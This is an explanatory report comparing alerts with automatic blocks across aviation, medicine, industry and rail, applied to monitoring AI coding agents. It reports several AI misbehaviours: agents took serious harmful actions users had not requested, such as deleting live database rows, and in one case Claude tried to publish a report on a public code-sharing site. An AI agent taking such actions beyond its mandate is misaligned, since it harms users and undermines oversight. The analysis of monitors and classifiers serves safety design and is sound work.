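Working air traffic controllers have more experience than students and more to lose. Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, looked for the cry-wolf effect in radar records from five American facilities. A conflict alert warns a controller that two aircraft may soon come closer together than the rules allow. For each of 497 alerts, the researchers recorded whether it was true, whether an aircraft then changed course and how long the change took.

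In the study, 47% of the alerts were false. But air traffic controllers at facilities with more false alerts did not miss more true ones, respond to them more slowly, or let more aircraft get too close. Many had acted before the alert appeared.

This conflicts less with the laboratory results than it may seem to. A precision of 53% is above the level at which slow responses became typical in the experiment by Getty and colleagues. Like the students in Manzey's later experiments, controllers can also check alerts, in their case by looking at their radar screens. They often have information that the software lacks, such as that a pilot is about to level off. And a controller who acts before an alert doesn't need to trust it, so the study provides little evidence about how people would respond if they depended on the alert to notice the problem.

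Most reviewers of AI alerts are in that weaker position. They may first hear of an agent when its alert arrives, whereas a controller watches the same aircraft for several minutes. A programmer who has been following an agent's work and knows why it is trying to delete a folder is closer to a controller.

Alerts are less reliable in other airspace. *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments* (Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai, 2008) estimated that 62% of conflict alerts and 91% of low-altitude warnings in en-route facilities were nuisances. Its estimates relied partly on how often controllers responded, so they can't show whether controllers were right to ignore an alert. In *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness* (2024), experts reviewed 315 conflict alerts that a West African system had produced over 11 months and judged all but two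 to be false. The reassuring American result may not hold there.

### Overridden medication alerts

Doctors get a warning when they prescribe a drug that may be unsafe for the patient, and in many systems they can override it with a click. *Overrides of medication-related clinical decision support alerts in outpatients* (Nanji, Slight and colleagues, 2014) covers 157,483 alerts over three years at clinics attached to two academic hospitals. Clinicians overrode about 53% of the alerts. The researchers reviewed a sample of these overrides and judged about 53% of them appropriate.

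A high override rate doesn't prove that people have stopped paying attention. Clinicians overrode 77% of allergy warnings and 78% of warnings about patients with poor kidney function. Researchers judged 92% of the allergy overrides appropriate, but only 12% of the kidney ones. The allergy warnings mostly wasted clinicians' time, whereas clinicians often rejected good advice in the kidney warnings. An AI company that counted only how often reviewers dismissed each kind of flag could not tell these two problems apart.

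### Too many alarms at once

Alarms can overwhelm people even when every alarm is true. Suppose a reviewer works without stopping, needs three minutes per alert, and receives 30 an hour. The reviewer can handle only 20 an hour, so the queue grows by ten every hour. After an eight-hour shift, 80 alerts are waiting, and a new one will wait four hours. If the AI does its damage within an hour, q for that alert is zero.

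The best-known industrial example is the explosion at Texaco's refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, on 24 July 1994. A control valve was shut while the control system showed it as open, and liquid eventually overfilled a drum on the way to the refinery's flare. In the 11 minutes before the explosion, two operators faced 275 alarms, about one every two and a half seconds. HSE's *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven* concludes that the excessive number of alarms made the operators respond less effectively.

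Fewer alarms might not have been enough. HSE also found that the control-room graphics gave no overview of the process, so operators had trouble working out how the alarms were connected. Staff had changed the plant without assessing the consequences, and kept trying to run the unit when they should have shut it down. The last point matters for the choice between halts and alerts because people busy answering alarms may not step back and decide to stop everything.

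IChemE's *Milford Haven incident summary 24 Jul 94* recommends limiting alarms to the number an operator can effectively monitor, and writing down the necessary response to each. Under EEMUA 191, an operator should receive no more than about one alarm every ten minutes on average in normal running, and no more than ten in the first ten minutes after a major upset. ISA-18.2, an American standard, treats more than ten alarms in ten minutes as an alarm flood, and the rate at Milford Haven was about 25 times that threshold.

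An average alarm rate can hide sudden floods of alarms. A plant that has 144 alarms in a day averages one every ten minutes, which is the target, even if 100 of them arrive in the 15 minutes after a pump fails. AI alerts probably cluster in the same way, because a faulty tool or a new jailbreak (a prompt that gets past a model's safeguards) can affect thousands of conversations at once.

### The silenced alarm on the Deepwater Horizon

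Managers sometimes silence an alarm to prevent false alarms before workers start ignoring it. The Deepwater Horizon, a drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico, exploded on 20 April 2010, killing 11 workers. Mike Williams, the rig's chief electronics technician, told investigators that its general alarm had been "inhibited". According to Claims Journal (2010), he said managers did not want false alarms waking people at three in the morning. According to WBUR's *Worker* (2010), he had asked about the settings in 2009 and believed a fully working system would probably have sounded before the explosion.

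The inhibited detectors still reported gas to the control panel but did not sound the alarm across the rig, according to the U.S. Coast Guard's *Report of Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Explosion, Fire, Sinking* (2011), quoted in gCaptain's *USCG Deepwater Horizon Investigation Report REVIEW*. gCaptain, a shipping news site, adds that crews may inhibit detectors in places such as welding shops, or cabins where steam from a shower can look like smoke. With the detectors inhibited, the rest of the crew depended on someone at the panel to notice the signal and raise the alarm by hand.

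Transocean, the rig's owner, disputed the account. It released statements from crew members who said they had heard alarms, and part of an April inspection report that found no inhibited gas detectors except those being serviced, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Technician for Deepwater Horizon testifies that warning system disabled*. Williams's view that an earlier alarm was likely is one witness's judgement, and it doesn't establish how many people would have escaped.

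The managers' reasoning was understandable, whatever the effect that night. Tired workers are dangerous on a drilling rig, and people who are woken often enough may stop getting up. But the managers could have made a narrower change, letting one doubtful detector alert only the control room and having the general alarm sound automatically whenever two detectors found gas. Most nights would still have been quiet, and everyone's warning would not have depended on one person. Similarly, if a monitor wakes an AI company's on-call engineer too often, the company could send single flags to a daytime queue and page the engineer only when several agree.

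### What a designer can change

Precision is usually the first thing to improve, and it helps to look for the few rules that cause most of the false flags. If one rule produced 600 of the 1,009 daily flags in the worked example and none of the nine true ones, removing it would raise precision from 0.9% to 2.2% and cut the reviewers' work by more than half.

When reviewers cannot check an alert, precision also affects whether they should be involved at all. Manzey and colleagues argue that if more than half of such alarms are true, designers might as well automate the response, because people will act on nearly all of them anyway. If fewer than half are true and misses are very harmful, they recommend requiring people to respond every time, as pilots must to collision warnings. In both cases, the person delays the response without adding any judgement. When the potential harm is severe, an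 automatic block can be the better choice under the cost formulas even at precision far below 50%.

The rate of alerts needs its own limit. The worked example produces 1,009 flags a day, or one every 86 seconds, about seven times the plant target for a single operator. A team of reviewers with no other duties could handle more than that, but each extra duty makes them less likely to check the alerts. Designers can often reduce the number of alerts without discarding any information. If an agent tries the same forbidden command 50 times, one alert with a count of 50 is more useful than 50 alerts.

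**Ranking by urgency** helps when alerts still arrive faster than people can read them. EEMUA 191 suggests giving about 5% of alarms high priority, 15% medium and 80% low, because a high priority means little if most alarms have it. The monitor's score alone is a poor way to rank AI alerts, because severity and timing also matter. A reviewer should see a 2% chance of a $100,000 harm before a 50% chance of a $100 harm, because the expected costs are $2,000 and $50. An alert about something that will be irreversible in five minutes should come before an equally serious one that can wait until tomorrow.

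Showing how likely each alarm is to be true may help, though the evidence is mixed, and even an alarm marked as probably false interrupts the person who receives it. Manzey and colleagues cite research in which such graded alarms improved decisions when people had no other information. But in Colcombe's experiments on aircraft conflict alerts, three-stage alerts did not make up for the harm that a low alarm threshold did to people's other work.

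**Showing evidence with each alert** is the change with the strongest experimental support. A reviewer learns almost nothing from an alert that says only "Possible destructive action". A better alert would show the exact command, the data it would delete, the date of the last backup and the user's original request. If this cut the average check from three minutes to the eight seconds it took in Manzey's second experiment, checking all 1,009 daily alerts would take a little over two hours instead of about 50. The evidence should come from the system's own records where possible, because an agent that has misunderstood its task may also give a misleading explanation of its actions.

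Reviewers also need the time and authority to use that evidence. Without them, the company has what Gaube and colleagues call an illusion of human control. A company can check for this problem by sending reviewers realistic test alerts during busy shifts and measuring how many they stop in time, which gives a direct estimate of q.

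## Does automatic action prevent more harm than a warning?

Anthropic used realistic test prompts to measure how often people stop an AI agent's dangerous commands, and found that an automatic classifier stopped far more of them. Automatic braking in cars and trains has also prevented more accidents than warnings have. But a hospital trial and two air crashes show that automatic action can cause harm, sometimes far more than a false warning would have.

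### People and a classifier judging the same commands

Claude Code can ask its user to approve each command, or it can run in auto mode, where a classifier decides instead. In the study that Anthropic published in August 2026, 1,053 paid professional testers worked on coding tasks in a test environment. They knew that someone was evaluating them but not what the evaluation was about. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the research vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Nothing dangerous ran, whatever the tester chose. The classifier judged the same commands:

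| | Tester stopped it | Tester approved it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked it | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Classifier allowed it | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

The testers stopped 13.6% of the dangerous commands, and the classifier blocked 89%. Process plants usually assume that an operator will fail to deal with one good alarm in ten, but these testers missed 86%. The share they stopped fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed the same.

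Using both the classifier and the testers would have helped very little. The testers caught only six of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, which would have raised the share stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%. If the two made mistakes independently, the testers should have caught about 16. The commands that the classifier missed seem to have been harder for people too.

In the worked example, where a review costs $5 and a false block costs $20, an alert can be the cheapest response only if people stop more than a quarter of the harms. Clicking on a prompt costs much less than $5, so prompts may be worthwhile where nothing better is available. But a company that counted on prompts to stop half of an agent's dangerous commands would overestimate its protection almost fourfold.

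### What the test leaves open

The testers had nothing of their own at stake, so a programmer who could lose a week's work might read the prompts more carefully than they did. But programmers who use the product every day might read them less carefully, because they see many more prompts than the testers did, and the testers' attention declined within a single session.

Anthropic did not report how often the classifier blocks harmless commands. A classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100% on this test. At Gusto, a company that uses auto mode, about 10% of sessions included a refusal, but that figure doesn't separate correct refusals from mistaken ones.

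The test also compared two detectors, but an operator choosing between a block and an alert usually has one detector and must decide how to use it. The testers had to notice one bad command among dozens of ordinary ones, unaided. If Claude Code had asked them only about commands the classifier had flagged, they would have seen far fewer prompts and had a reason to look closely at each. The result is strong evidence against asking people to approve every command, but much weaker evidence against asking them about the few that look dangerous.

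Data from real use support this. Users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval. The high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless, since most commands are harmless. Users may also reject a safe plan because they want something different. Still, they evidently do object when they care about the question.

Many users have stopped answering permission prompts altogether, like the factory workers who bypassed machine guards that slowed them down. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the permission checks bypassed. As of June 2026, nearly half of active users of the command-line version had written a rule letting some shell commands run without approval, and 62% had at some point bypassed the checks or told the program not to ask again about such commands.

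Anthropic also looked for actual damage in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using a model to grade the harm in each. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, compared with 2.4% of flagged sessions in auto mode.

These users chose their own mode, so those who chose auto mode may have been more experienced or working on safer tasks. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions. Suppose that out of 100,000 sessions of each kind, the safety systems flagged 100 manual sessions and 300 auto mode sessions. Then about 6 manual sessions and 7 auto mode sessions would contain serious harm, and auto mode's apparent advantage would disappear. Anthropic's article gives no flagging rates, so readers can't tell whether something like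 this happened.

Despite these results, Anthropic advises users to review Claude's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to production systems. This advice is compatible with the results if such changes are rare enough for users to review each one carefully.

### Collision warnings and automatic braking

Cars allow a closer comparison, because the same danger can set off a warning, the brakes or both. A forward collision warning alerts the driver when the car is about to run into the one ahead. Automatic emergency braking also slows the car if the driver doesn't.

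Cicchino (2017), in *Effectiveness of forward collision warning and autonomous emergency braking systems*, compared crash rates in 22 American states between cars with these systems and cars of the same models whose buyers had not chosen them. Aukema, Berman and colleagues, in *Real-World Effectiveness of Model Year 2015–2020 Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*, used data on 47 million vehicles and police reports from 13 states. The table gives the reduction in crashes in which the equipped car hit another from behind:

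| Study and type of crash | Warning alone | Warning and braking |
|---|---|---|
| Cicchino, all crashes | 27% | 50% |
| Cicchino, crashes with injuries | 20% | 56% |
| Aukema and colleagues, all crashes | 16% | 49% |
| Aukema and colleagues, crashes with injuries | 19% | 53% |

Cicchino also studied a Volvo system that braked at speeds up to 19 mph without warning the driver first. It cut these crashes by 43%, more than warnings alone did. But the 43% estimate came from comparing Volvos with other makers' luxury cars, whose drivers may have been different.

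Automatic braking had a drawback, though. Other drivers ran into the back of cars with both systems 20% more often than into cars with neither. For cars with warnings alone, these crashes were 13% less common, perhaps because a driver who heeds a warning slows down more gradually. Suppose a group of cars with neither system would hit other cars 100 times and be hit from behind 100 times. With warnings alone, the numbers would be 73 and 87, or 160 crashes in total. With braking as well, they would be 50 and 120, or 170 crashes.

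By that count, warnings alone do slightly better. But the count gives a light bump the same weight as a serious crash, and automatic braking prevented far more of the injury-causing crashes in which the equipped car hit the one ahead. The extra hits from behind should also become rarer as more of the following cars get automatic brakes.

The larger study also relies on hits from behind. Aukema and colleagues didn't know how far each car had travelled, so they used crashes in which another car hit it from behind as a measure of how much it was on the road. If unequipped cars hit others 1,000 times for every 1,000 hits they received, and equipped cars did so 510 times, that counted as a 49% reduction. This method works only if the equipment doesn't change how often a car gets hit. If Cicchino's figures applied to the same cars, the true reductions would be about 39% for warning and braking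 together and 27% for warnings alone. Braking would still prevent more striking crashes than warnings alone, but by a smaller margin than in the headline figures.

The work by Aukema and colleagues was part of PARTS, a data-sharing partnership between carmakers and the US road safety regulator, NHTSA. PARTS's *A Study on Real-world Effectiveness of Model Year 2015–2023 Advanced Driver Assistance* (2025) covers 98 million vehicles and puts the reduction at 46% for the oldest models and 52% for the newest. PARTS no longer estimates the effect of collision warnings alone, because so few newer models have warnings without automatic braking.

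Systems that keep a car in its lane show the same pattern with much smaller effects. *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (PARTS, 2025) found that a lane departure warning alone made no significant difference to how often cars ran off the road. Adding automatic steering corrections cut these crashes by 5.3%, and those with moderate or worse injuries by 9.2%. Automatic braking for pedestrians and cyclists cut the crashes it targets by only 8.5%. PARTS knew which systems each car had when it left the factory but not whether the driver had switched them off, so the estimates may understate how well the systems work when they are on.

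False braking is the equivalent of a spurious trip. NHTSA's *Inadvertent Automatic Emergency Braking* (2025) covers an investigation of about 295,000 Honda Insights and Passports. NHTSA had reviewed reports about 475 vehicles, roughly one in 620, and three of the reports alleged that false braking had caused a crash. Some owners complained that dealers had called the behaviour normal. In a larger investigation of Honda CR-Vs and Accords, NHTSA counted reports of 47 crashes and 93 incidents with injuries. These reports are allegations, and many drivers probably never report a false stop, so we can't calculate a reliable rate from them.

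The US government is nevertheless making automatic braking compulsory on new cars, although it has moved to give manufacturers more time, according to NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*.

### A warning that train drivers could cancel

British railways have tried both warnings and automatic action to deal with drivers who pass red signals. The older system is the Automatic Warning System (AWS). When a train approaches a red or yellow signal, a horn sounds in the cab, and the brakes come on unless the driver presses a button. After the driver presses it, a display called the sunflower serves as a reminder of the warning.

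The system was designed to stop the train unless the driver pressed a button, but the button made it work like an ordinary warning. McLeod, Walker and Mills, in *Assessing the Human Factors risks in extending the use of AWS*, surveyed 277 drivers, and 56% said they had cancelled a warning "automatically" at least once. In recordings of 11 warnings on a train, the driver was already pressing the button before the horn sounded in seven cases, and took an average of 0.6 seconds to respond in the other four. Eleven warnings are too few to generalise from, but they are consistent with the survey.

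Drivers had reasons for this habit. The horn is the same for a red signal, a yellow signal and many speed restrictions, and the driver often doesn't need to brake straight away. In five of the 11 recorded cases the driver accelerated, which McLeod and colleagues consider mostly legitimate. But between 1996 and 2002, the most common reason for passing a red signal was that the driver had not responded to an earlier caution signal. Typically, they had cancelled the warning correctly and then misjudged what it referred to.

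According to the trade magazine *Rail Engineer* (2015), a driver may also cancel a warning, stop at a station and then set off without checking whether the next signal is still red. The magazine adds that staff can isolate the equipment, as had happened on the train that crashed at Southall in 1997, killing seven people. Queensland's railways in Australia still use a version of the warning system that gives the same alert for red and other restrictive signals. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) closed this safety issue without a fix, partly because changing the technology across the network would be so difficult (*Automatic warning system alert limitations*).

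### Automatic train stopping

The newer Train Protection and Warning System (TPWS) brakes a train that passes a protected signal at red or approaches one too fast. The railways finished installing it at about 13,000 signals in 2003. Drivers can press an override button before passing a red signal with the signaller's permission, but they can't prevent the braking just by acknowledging a warning, as they can with the older system. A British minister told Parliament that nobody had passed a red signal by cancelling TPWS, because drivers could not switch it off (Hansard, 2003).

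Britain's rail regulator, ORR, estimates in *Command, Control and Signalling* (2025) that the risk from trains passing red signals on main lines has fallen by about 85%. Nobody has died in a main-line accident of this kind since the 1999 regulations came into force, requiring the Train Protection and Warning System (TPWS), which brakes trains automatically.

Only part of the improvement came from TPWS. Over the same years, the industry also campaigned to make drivers pass fewer red signals and withdrew an old type of carriage, according to the Train Protection Strategy Group's *The Strategy for the Train Protection and Warning System (TPWS)* (2015). *Risk assessment of the Chiltern train protection strategy* attributes a 90% fall in risk to TPWS and other measures together. TPWS was also added to the older warning, so the figures show the benefit of having both.

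There is better evidence that the equipment works when needed. Between January 2002 and April 2013, trains passed red signals 1,770 times in places where TPWS should have applied the brakes, and it failed five times. That is a probability of failure on demand of about 0.003, within the SIL 2 band. The Train Protection Strategy Group counts only one of the five as an undetected equipment failure, since the others involved a power cut, a wrongly removed fuse and equipment that staff had already isolated. The count of five is more useful for judging safety, because the brakes didn't come on in any of those cases.

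Drivers could still undo the protection. By the end of 2014, TPWS had stopped 929 trains whose drivers had passed a red signal without braking. In 41 cases (about 4%), the driver reset the equipment and drove on without permission. One explanation is that the driver didn't realise why the train had stopped. McLeod and colleagues describe a scenario in which a driver passes a red signal, overlooks the TPWS light, assumes the older warning system has malfunctioned, and sets off again towards the danger. Newer trains have separate indicator lights that make the reason clearer.

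The strategy group also suspected that false stops made drivers more willing to reset and continue. At speed restrictions, TPWS used one setting for trains with very different brakes, so it often stopped trains that would have slowed down in time. These stops fell from 59 a month in 2004–05 to 36 a month in 2012–14, mainly because drivers learned where they happened and approached more slowly. The railway changed the settings at 660 buffer stops (the barriers at the ends of tracks) to let trains approach slightly faster, which greatly reduced false stops and kept most of the safety benefit.

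Automatic action was worth paying for at junctions, where trains can collide, but not at most other signals. The railway did not install TPWS at about 17,000 signals on plain stretches of track, where the risk is lower. Equipping them would have cost about £25,000 each, and the strategy group calculated that the remaining risk could justify equipping at most about 630 of them.

### A drug block that worked too well

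Brian Strom and colleagues compared a block with a milder response in a randomised hospital trial published in 2010. They studied doctors who tried to prescribe warfarin, which prevents blood clots, together with the common antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole. Patients who take both drugs are much more likely to bleed.

The researchers randomly assigned 1,981 clinicians in Philadelphia to two groups. If a clinician in the first group ordered both drugs, the computer blocked the order unless the clinician certified, by a deliberately inconvenient method, that the patient needed the combination. Penn Medicine calls this a "nearly hard stop". In the second group, a pharmacist intervened, which was the hospitals' usual procedure.

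Clinicians dropped the order after 111 of 194 blocks (57.2%), compared with 20 of 148 alerts in the comparison group (13.5%). The university's ethics board stopped the trial after about six months because four patients in the block group had waited for a drug they needed, two for warfarin and two for the antibiotic. None came to harm. The board had at first refused to approve the trial because it thought the block would so obviously work that withholding it from the comparison group would be unethical.

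If clinicians in the first group had responded like those in the other, they would have dropped about 26 of the 194 orders. The block therefore changed about 85 decisions, and it delayed treatment for four patients. On these figures, it did more good than harm only if one delay was less than about 21 times as bad as one unwanted combination. The trial doesn't show whether this was true, partly because an order that the clinician didn't repeat within ten minutes counted as dropped, and therefore as a success, even if the patient urgently needed the drug.

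The two hospitals kept the pharmacist's call. About 300 of their patients a year still received both drugs, sometimes for good reasons such as HIV. According to HCPLive's *Do CPOE Alerts Do More Harm Than Good*, Strom thought hard alerts should be used "extremely judiciously", in situations with no alternative. One example was prescribing isotretinoin, which can cause birth defects, to a pregnant woman.

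### MCAS and the single sensor

In one well-known case, automatic action on the Boeing 737 MAX killed people. Boeing added a program called MCAS because the plane's large engines tended to push the nose up when the wing met the air at a steep angle. If that angle became too steep, MCAS moved part of the tail to push the nose down, without a command from the pilots. It relied on only one of the plane's two sensors for measuring the angle.

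That sensor failed on Lion Air Flight 610 in October 2018 and on Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 in March 2019. MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down in level or climbing flight, and the two crashes killed 346 people.

The same false readings also set off a warning, the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column when the plane seems close to stalling. The evening before the Lion Air crash, a different crew flew the same aircraft with the same fault. They switched off the electric motor that MCAS used to move the tail and adjusted the tail by hand. The stick shaker kept vibrating, but they reached Jakarta safely. The false warning distracted the crew on that flight, but MCAS's false action endangered the aircraft until they disabled it.

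In theory, every crew had that override. But Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manuals, so the Lion Air crews had to work out what was moving the tail while several warnings were going off. The Ethiopian crew knew about MCAS and switched off the motor, but by then the plane was flying so fast that they couldn't turn the manual wheel against the force of the air. When they restored the power, MCAS pushed the nose down again.

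Before the plane returned to service, Boeing changed MCAS to compare both sensors and do nothing if they disagreed. It now acts only once each time the angle becomes too steep, and the pilots can always overpower it by pulling on the control column. Requiring two sensors to agree makes MCAS more likely to stay inactive when it should act, but a missed activation is much less dangerous than a false one near the ground.

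### What separates the successes from the failures

The five kinds of automatic action differ in more than how well they detect danger:

| Automatic action | Time for a person to respond | Condition afterwards | Usual cost of a false action | Override |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car brakes | A second or two | Safe, unless another car is close behind | A jolt, occasionally a crash | Steer or accelerate, in many cars |
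| Train brakes | Seconds | Safe | A delay | Reset, with the signaller's permission |
| Drug block | Usually hours or days | Unsafe for a patient who needs the drug | Delayed treatment | Slow by design |
| Original MCAS | Seconds | Unsafe near the ground | Possible loss of the aircraft | Hard to identify, sometimes too heavy to use |
| Blocked agent command | Often seconds | Usually safe | Lost time | Approve it or run it by hand |

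Automatic systems react faster than people, so they can act when a person would be too late, and they can wait for better evidence before acting. At 60 mph, a car covers about 27 metres a second. If a driver needs 1.5 seconds to react, a warning has to sound about 40 metres before automatic brakes would have to act. In those 40 metres the car ahead may turn off or speed up, so the warning will be wrong more often. TPWS has a similar advantage over the older horn, which sounds at every yellow signal, because TPWS acts only when a train has passed a red signal or is going too fast to stop.

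The drug block had no such advantage, because dangerous bleeding from the combination usually takes days to develop, leaving time for a pharmacist to phone the doctor. A more persuasive call might have prevented many of the same prescriptions without delaying urgent treatment.

MCAS had to act quickly, so the need for speed alone doesn't make automatic action a good idea. A train is generally safe once it stops, but pushing a plane's nose down is safe only if the plane is about to stall. Even a stopped train eventually has to move again, and ORR warns that the procedures for moving trains after a signalling failure rely on people following rules and communicating well, with few technical safeguards to catch their mistakes.

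A mistaken automatic action should also do little harm and be easy to reverse. When a classifier wrongly blocks an agent's command, the agent can usually try another approach or ask the user, and the files stay unchanged. In one case at Anthropic, an upload to an internal drive failed, and Claude tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site. The classifier blocked this and prompted the user to decide what to do next. If the user had wanted the report to be public, the block would have delayed them by a few seconds, while a leak might have been permanent.

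Overrides can fail by being too easy or too hard to use. Train drivers could cancel the old warning in half a second without thinking, while the Ethiopian pilots couldn't use their override when they needed it. TPWS strikes a better balance because it stops the train first, and the driver then has to contact the signaller, who can see whether the line ahead is clear. An equivalent monitor for an AI agent would hold the command, show the user exactly what it would change, and let the user approve that one command without switching off the monitor for the rest of the session.

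## Does stopping an AI agent mid-task improve the outcome?

A classifier that blocks one dangerous command usually lets the agent continue its task. Other monitors predict whether the whole task will fail, so that the system can undo the last action, start again or hand the work to a stronger model. In several experiments published in 2026, intervening made the results worse even when the predictions were good. These monitors predict only what will happen if the agent continues, so the operator also needs to know whether the available intervention would do any better.

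### An accurate critic that did harm

In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model as a "critic" that read each step of an agent's work and estimated the chance that the task would fail. The critic achieved an AUROC of 0.94 on tasks it had not seen in training. AUROC is the probability that a monitor gives a higher failure score to a randomly chosen failed case than to a randomly chosen successful one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1.

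The researchers then let the critic interrupt agents up to three times per task. Whenever it put the chance of failure above 60%, the system either undid the agent's latest action and let it try again, or kept the action and added a warning. They tried both responses with and without a correction for the critic's overconfidence. The table gives the best of these four versions for each model, on questions that require combining several facts (HotPotQA) and on household chores simulated in text (ALFWorld):

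| Tasks | Agent's model | Success without critic | Success with critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotPotQA | Qwen-3-8B | 57.0% | 54.7% |
| HotPotQA | GLM-4.7 | 70.3% | 70.3% |
| HotPotQA | MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0% | 38.5% |
| ALFWorld | Qwen-3-8B | 5.8% | 8.6% |
| ALFWorld | GLM-4.7 | 14.7% | 15.8% |
| ALFWorld | MiniMax-M2.1 | 16.1% | 16.6% |

The same critic lowered one model's score by about 26 points and didn't change another's. The interruptions only spoiled successes that the agent would have reached within its first two steps. In one case, the agent immediately identified which star of *Roseanne* appears in *Scream 2*. The critic interrupted, the agent started searching, and the searches set off more interruptions until the agent ran out of steps without answering. MiniMax left 3.3% of the HotPotQA questions unanswered without the critic and 46.1% when the critic could interrupt.

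In a test with Qwen on HotPotQA, success fell from 57% without interruptions to 51% when the critic decided when to interrupt, and to 49% when interruptions were equally frequent but random. Vasudev and colleagues calculate that even a perfect critic, which interrupted only the runs that were going to fail, would raise success on these questions by only 4 to 8 percentage points. Running each task twice and always keeping the better answer would raise it by 7 to 11 points, though an operator often can't tell which answer is better.

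### The condition for interruption to help

Let p now stand for the share of tasks that the agent fails on its own. Let r be the share of those failures that interruption turns into successes, and d the share of successes that it turns into failures. Interruption gains pr and loses (1 − p)d, so it helps when pr > (1 − p)d. Collecting the terms that contain p gives

p > d / (r + d)

In one set of 100 HotPotQA tasks, Qwen failed 42 and solved 58 on its own. Interruption rescued 7 of the 42 failures (17%) and disrupted 11 of the 58 successes (19%), a net loss of four tasks. At those rates, interruption would have helped only if Qwen had failed more than 53% of the tasks on its own, rather than 42%.

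The critic's accuracy affects the formula only through r and d, which also depend on the agent's ability to use an interruption. That ability varied greatly between models.

For ALFWorld, Vasudev and colleagues first ran a pilot on 50 tasks. Qwen failed about 89% of them on its own. Interruption rescued about 12% of the failures and disrupted about 56% of the successes, so the threshold was 0.56 / (0.12 + 0.56), or 82%. Since 89% is above 82%, the formula predicted a gain:

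0.893 × 0.12 − 0.107 × 0.56 ≈ 0.047, or 4.7 points

An intervention that turns more than half of an agent's successes into failures can still be worthwhile if the agent would otherwise rarely succeed. In the full test on 202 tasks, the best version of the critic gained 2.8 points.

They recommend that operators run a similar pilot before letting any critic interrupt. The operator gives the agent the same 50 to 100 tasks with and without interruption, counts the rescues and disruptions, and turns interruption on only if p is above the threshold by a safe margin.

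The formula is simple arithmetic, so it always fits the tasks used to measure r and d. It makes a prediction only about new tasks, and the only pilot described in detail is the one on ALFWorld. An agent that solves a tenth of 50 tasks has about five successes, so that pilot's estimate of d rests on very few cases, even with repeated runs. If the true r had been 6% instead of 12%, the threshold would have been 90% and interruption would have done slight harm. A pilot of this size can more reliably detect a large loss, since a drop of 26 percentage points would mean 13 fewer successes in 50 tasks.

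### What a high AUROC can hide

A monitor can have a high AUROC because it identifies hard tasks, even if its scores don't reflect how the current attempt is going. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two programming tasks that an agent attempted ten times each. The agent solved one task nine times and the other once. A monitor that gives every attempt at the second task a higher failure score, whatever the agent does, has an AUROC of 0.90. But it gives all ten attempts at the same task the same score, so it can't help anyone decide which of them to stop.

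They then compared successful and failed attempts at the same task by the same model. On this stricter test, existing monitors had an AUROC of only about 0.50 to 0.55 early in a run. They did better later in a run and with weaker models. When the researchers replayed recorded runs under a fixed computing budget, stopping runs early helped only once the AUROC reached about 0.84 to 0.93. The study did not include Vasudev and colleagues' critic, but that critic's 0.94 came from steps in just 21 tasks, so much of it may also reflect differences between tasks.

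The right remedy for a failure depends on its cause. In *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?*, Shi and Assunção (2026) distinguish three causes of failure in coding agents. If the model is capable of the task but this attempt went badly, the agent should try again. If the model is too weak, a stronger one should take over. If the task is too hard for any available model, the operator should stop or ask a person. The predictors they tested added no measurable information beyond how hard the task was and which model was attempting it. Alarms based on these predictors would therefore tend to flag hard tasks, where another attempt is least likely to help.

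### The same risk can need opposite actions

In *Calibration Is Not Control*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) studied agents that could continue, hand the task to an expert or quit. Their ALFWorld scoring gives 1 point for a success, −1 for a failure and 0 for quitting. It subtracts 0.05 points for a handoff and 0.01 for each step.

Suppose two agents are each 80% likely to fail if they continue. The first has been searching the wrong rooms, and an expert who took over would succeed 90% of the time. The second has made a mistake that nobody can undo, and an expert would succeed only 5% of the time. Leaving out the cost of steps, the expected scores are:

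| | Continue | Hand off | Quit | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First agent | −0.60 | 0.75 | 0 | Hand off |
| Second agent | −0.60 | −0.95 | 0 | Quit |

The value of intervening is the expected score after a handoff minus the expected score from continuing. It is 1.35 for the first agent and −0.35 for the second, although a failure monitor would rate both agents the same.

Recalibration adjusts a monitor's scores to match actual failure rates, so that about 80% of runs with a score of 80% fail. But it can't separate two agents with the same score, because it gives both the same new score, and any threshold that flags one still flags the other. In the experiments, recalibration cut the average error in one confidence score from 0.463 to 0.006 without improving the decisions at all. Among runs with a failure score above 0.7, handing off was best in 46% and quitting was best in 48%.

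To learn the value of intervening, the researchers needed to know what would have happened under each action, but an ordinary log records only the action taken. They used a method they call branching, in which they replayed each run to a chosen point, let the agent continue from there, and then returned to the same point and handed the task to an expert.

They used the results to train two predictors that differed only in what they predicted. One predicted failure, and the other predicted the score after a handoff. Both used the same 26 facts about the run so far, such as the number of steps taken. The researchers judged each predictor by its regret, which is the average gap between the score of the chosen action and the score of the best one. Regret was 0.51 for the failure predictor and 0.09 for the handoff predictor.

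Those tests used the simulator's own near-perfect planner as the expert. Zhang and colleagues also ran live tests on 300 new tasks, with OpenAI's GPT-5.4 taking over from smaller models:

| Policy | Handed off | Succeeded | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always continue | 0% | 24% | −0.72 |
| Act on the predicted risk of failure | 48% | 37% | −0.15 |
| Act on the predicted result of each action | 35% | 45% | 0.02 |
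| Always hand off | 100% | 40% | −0.39 |
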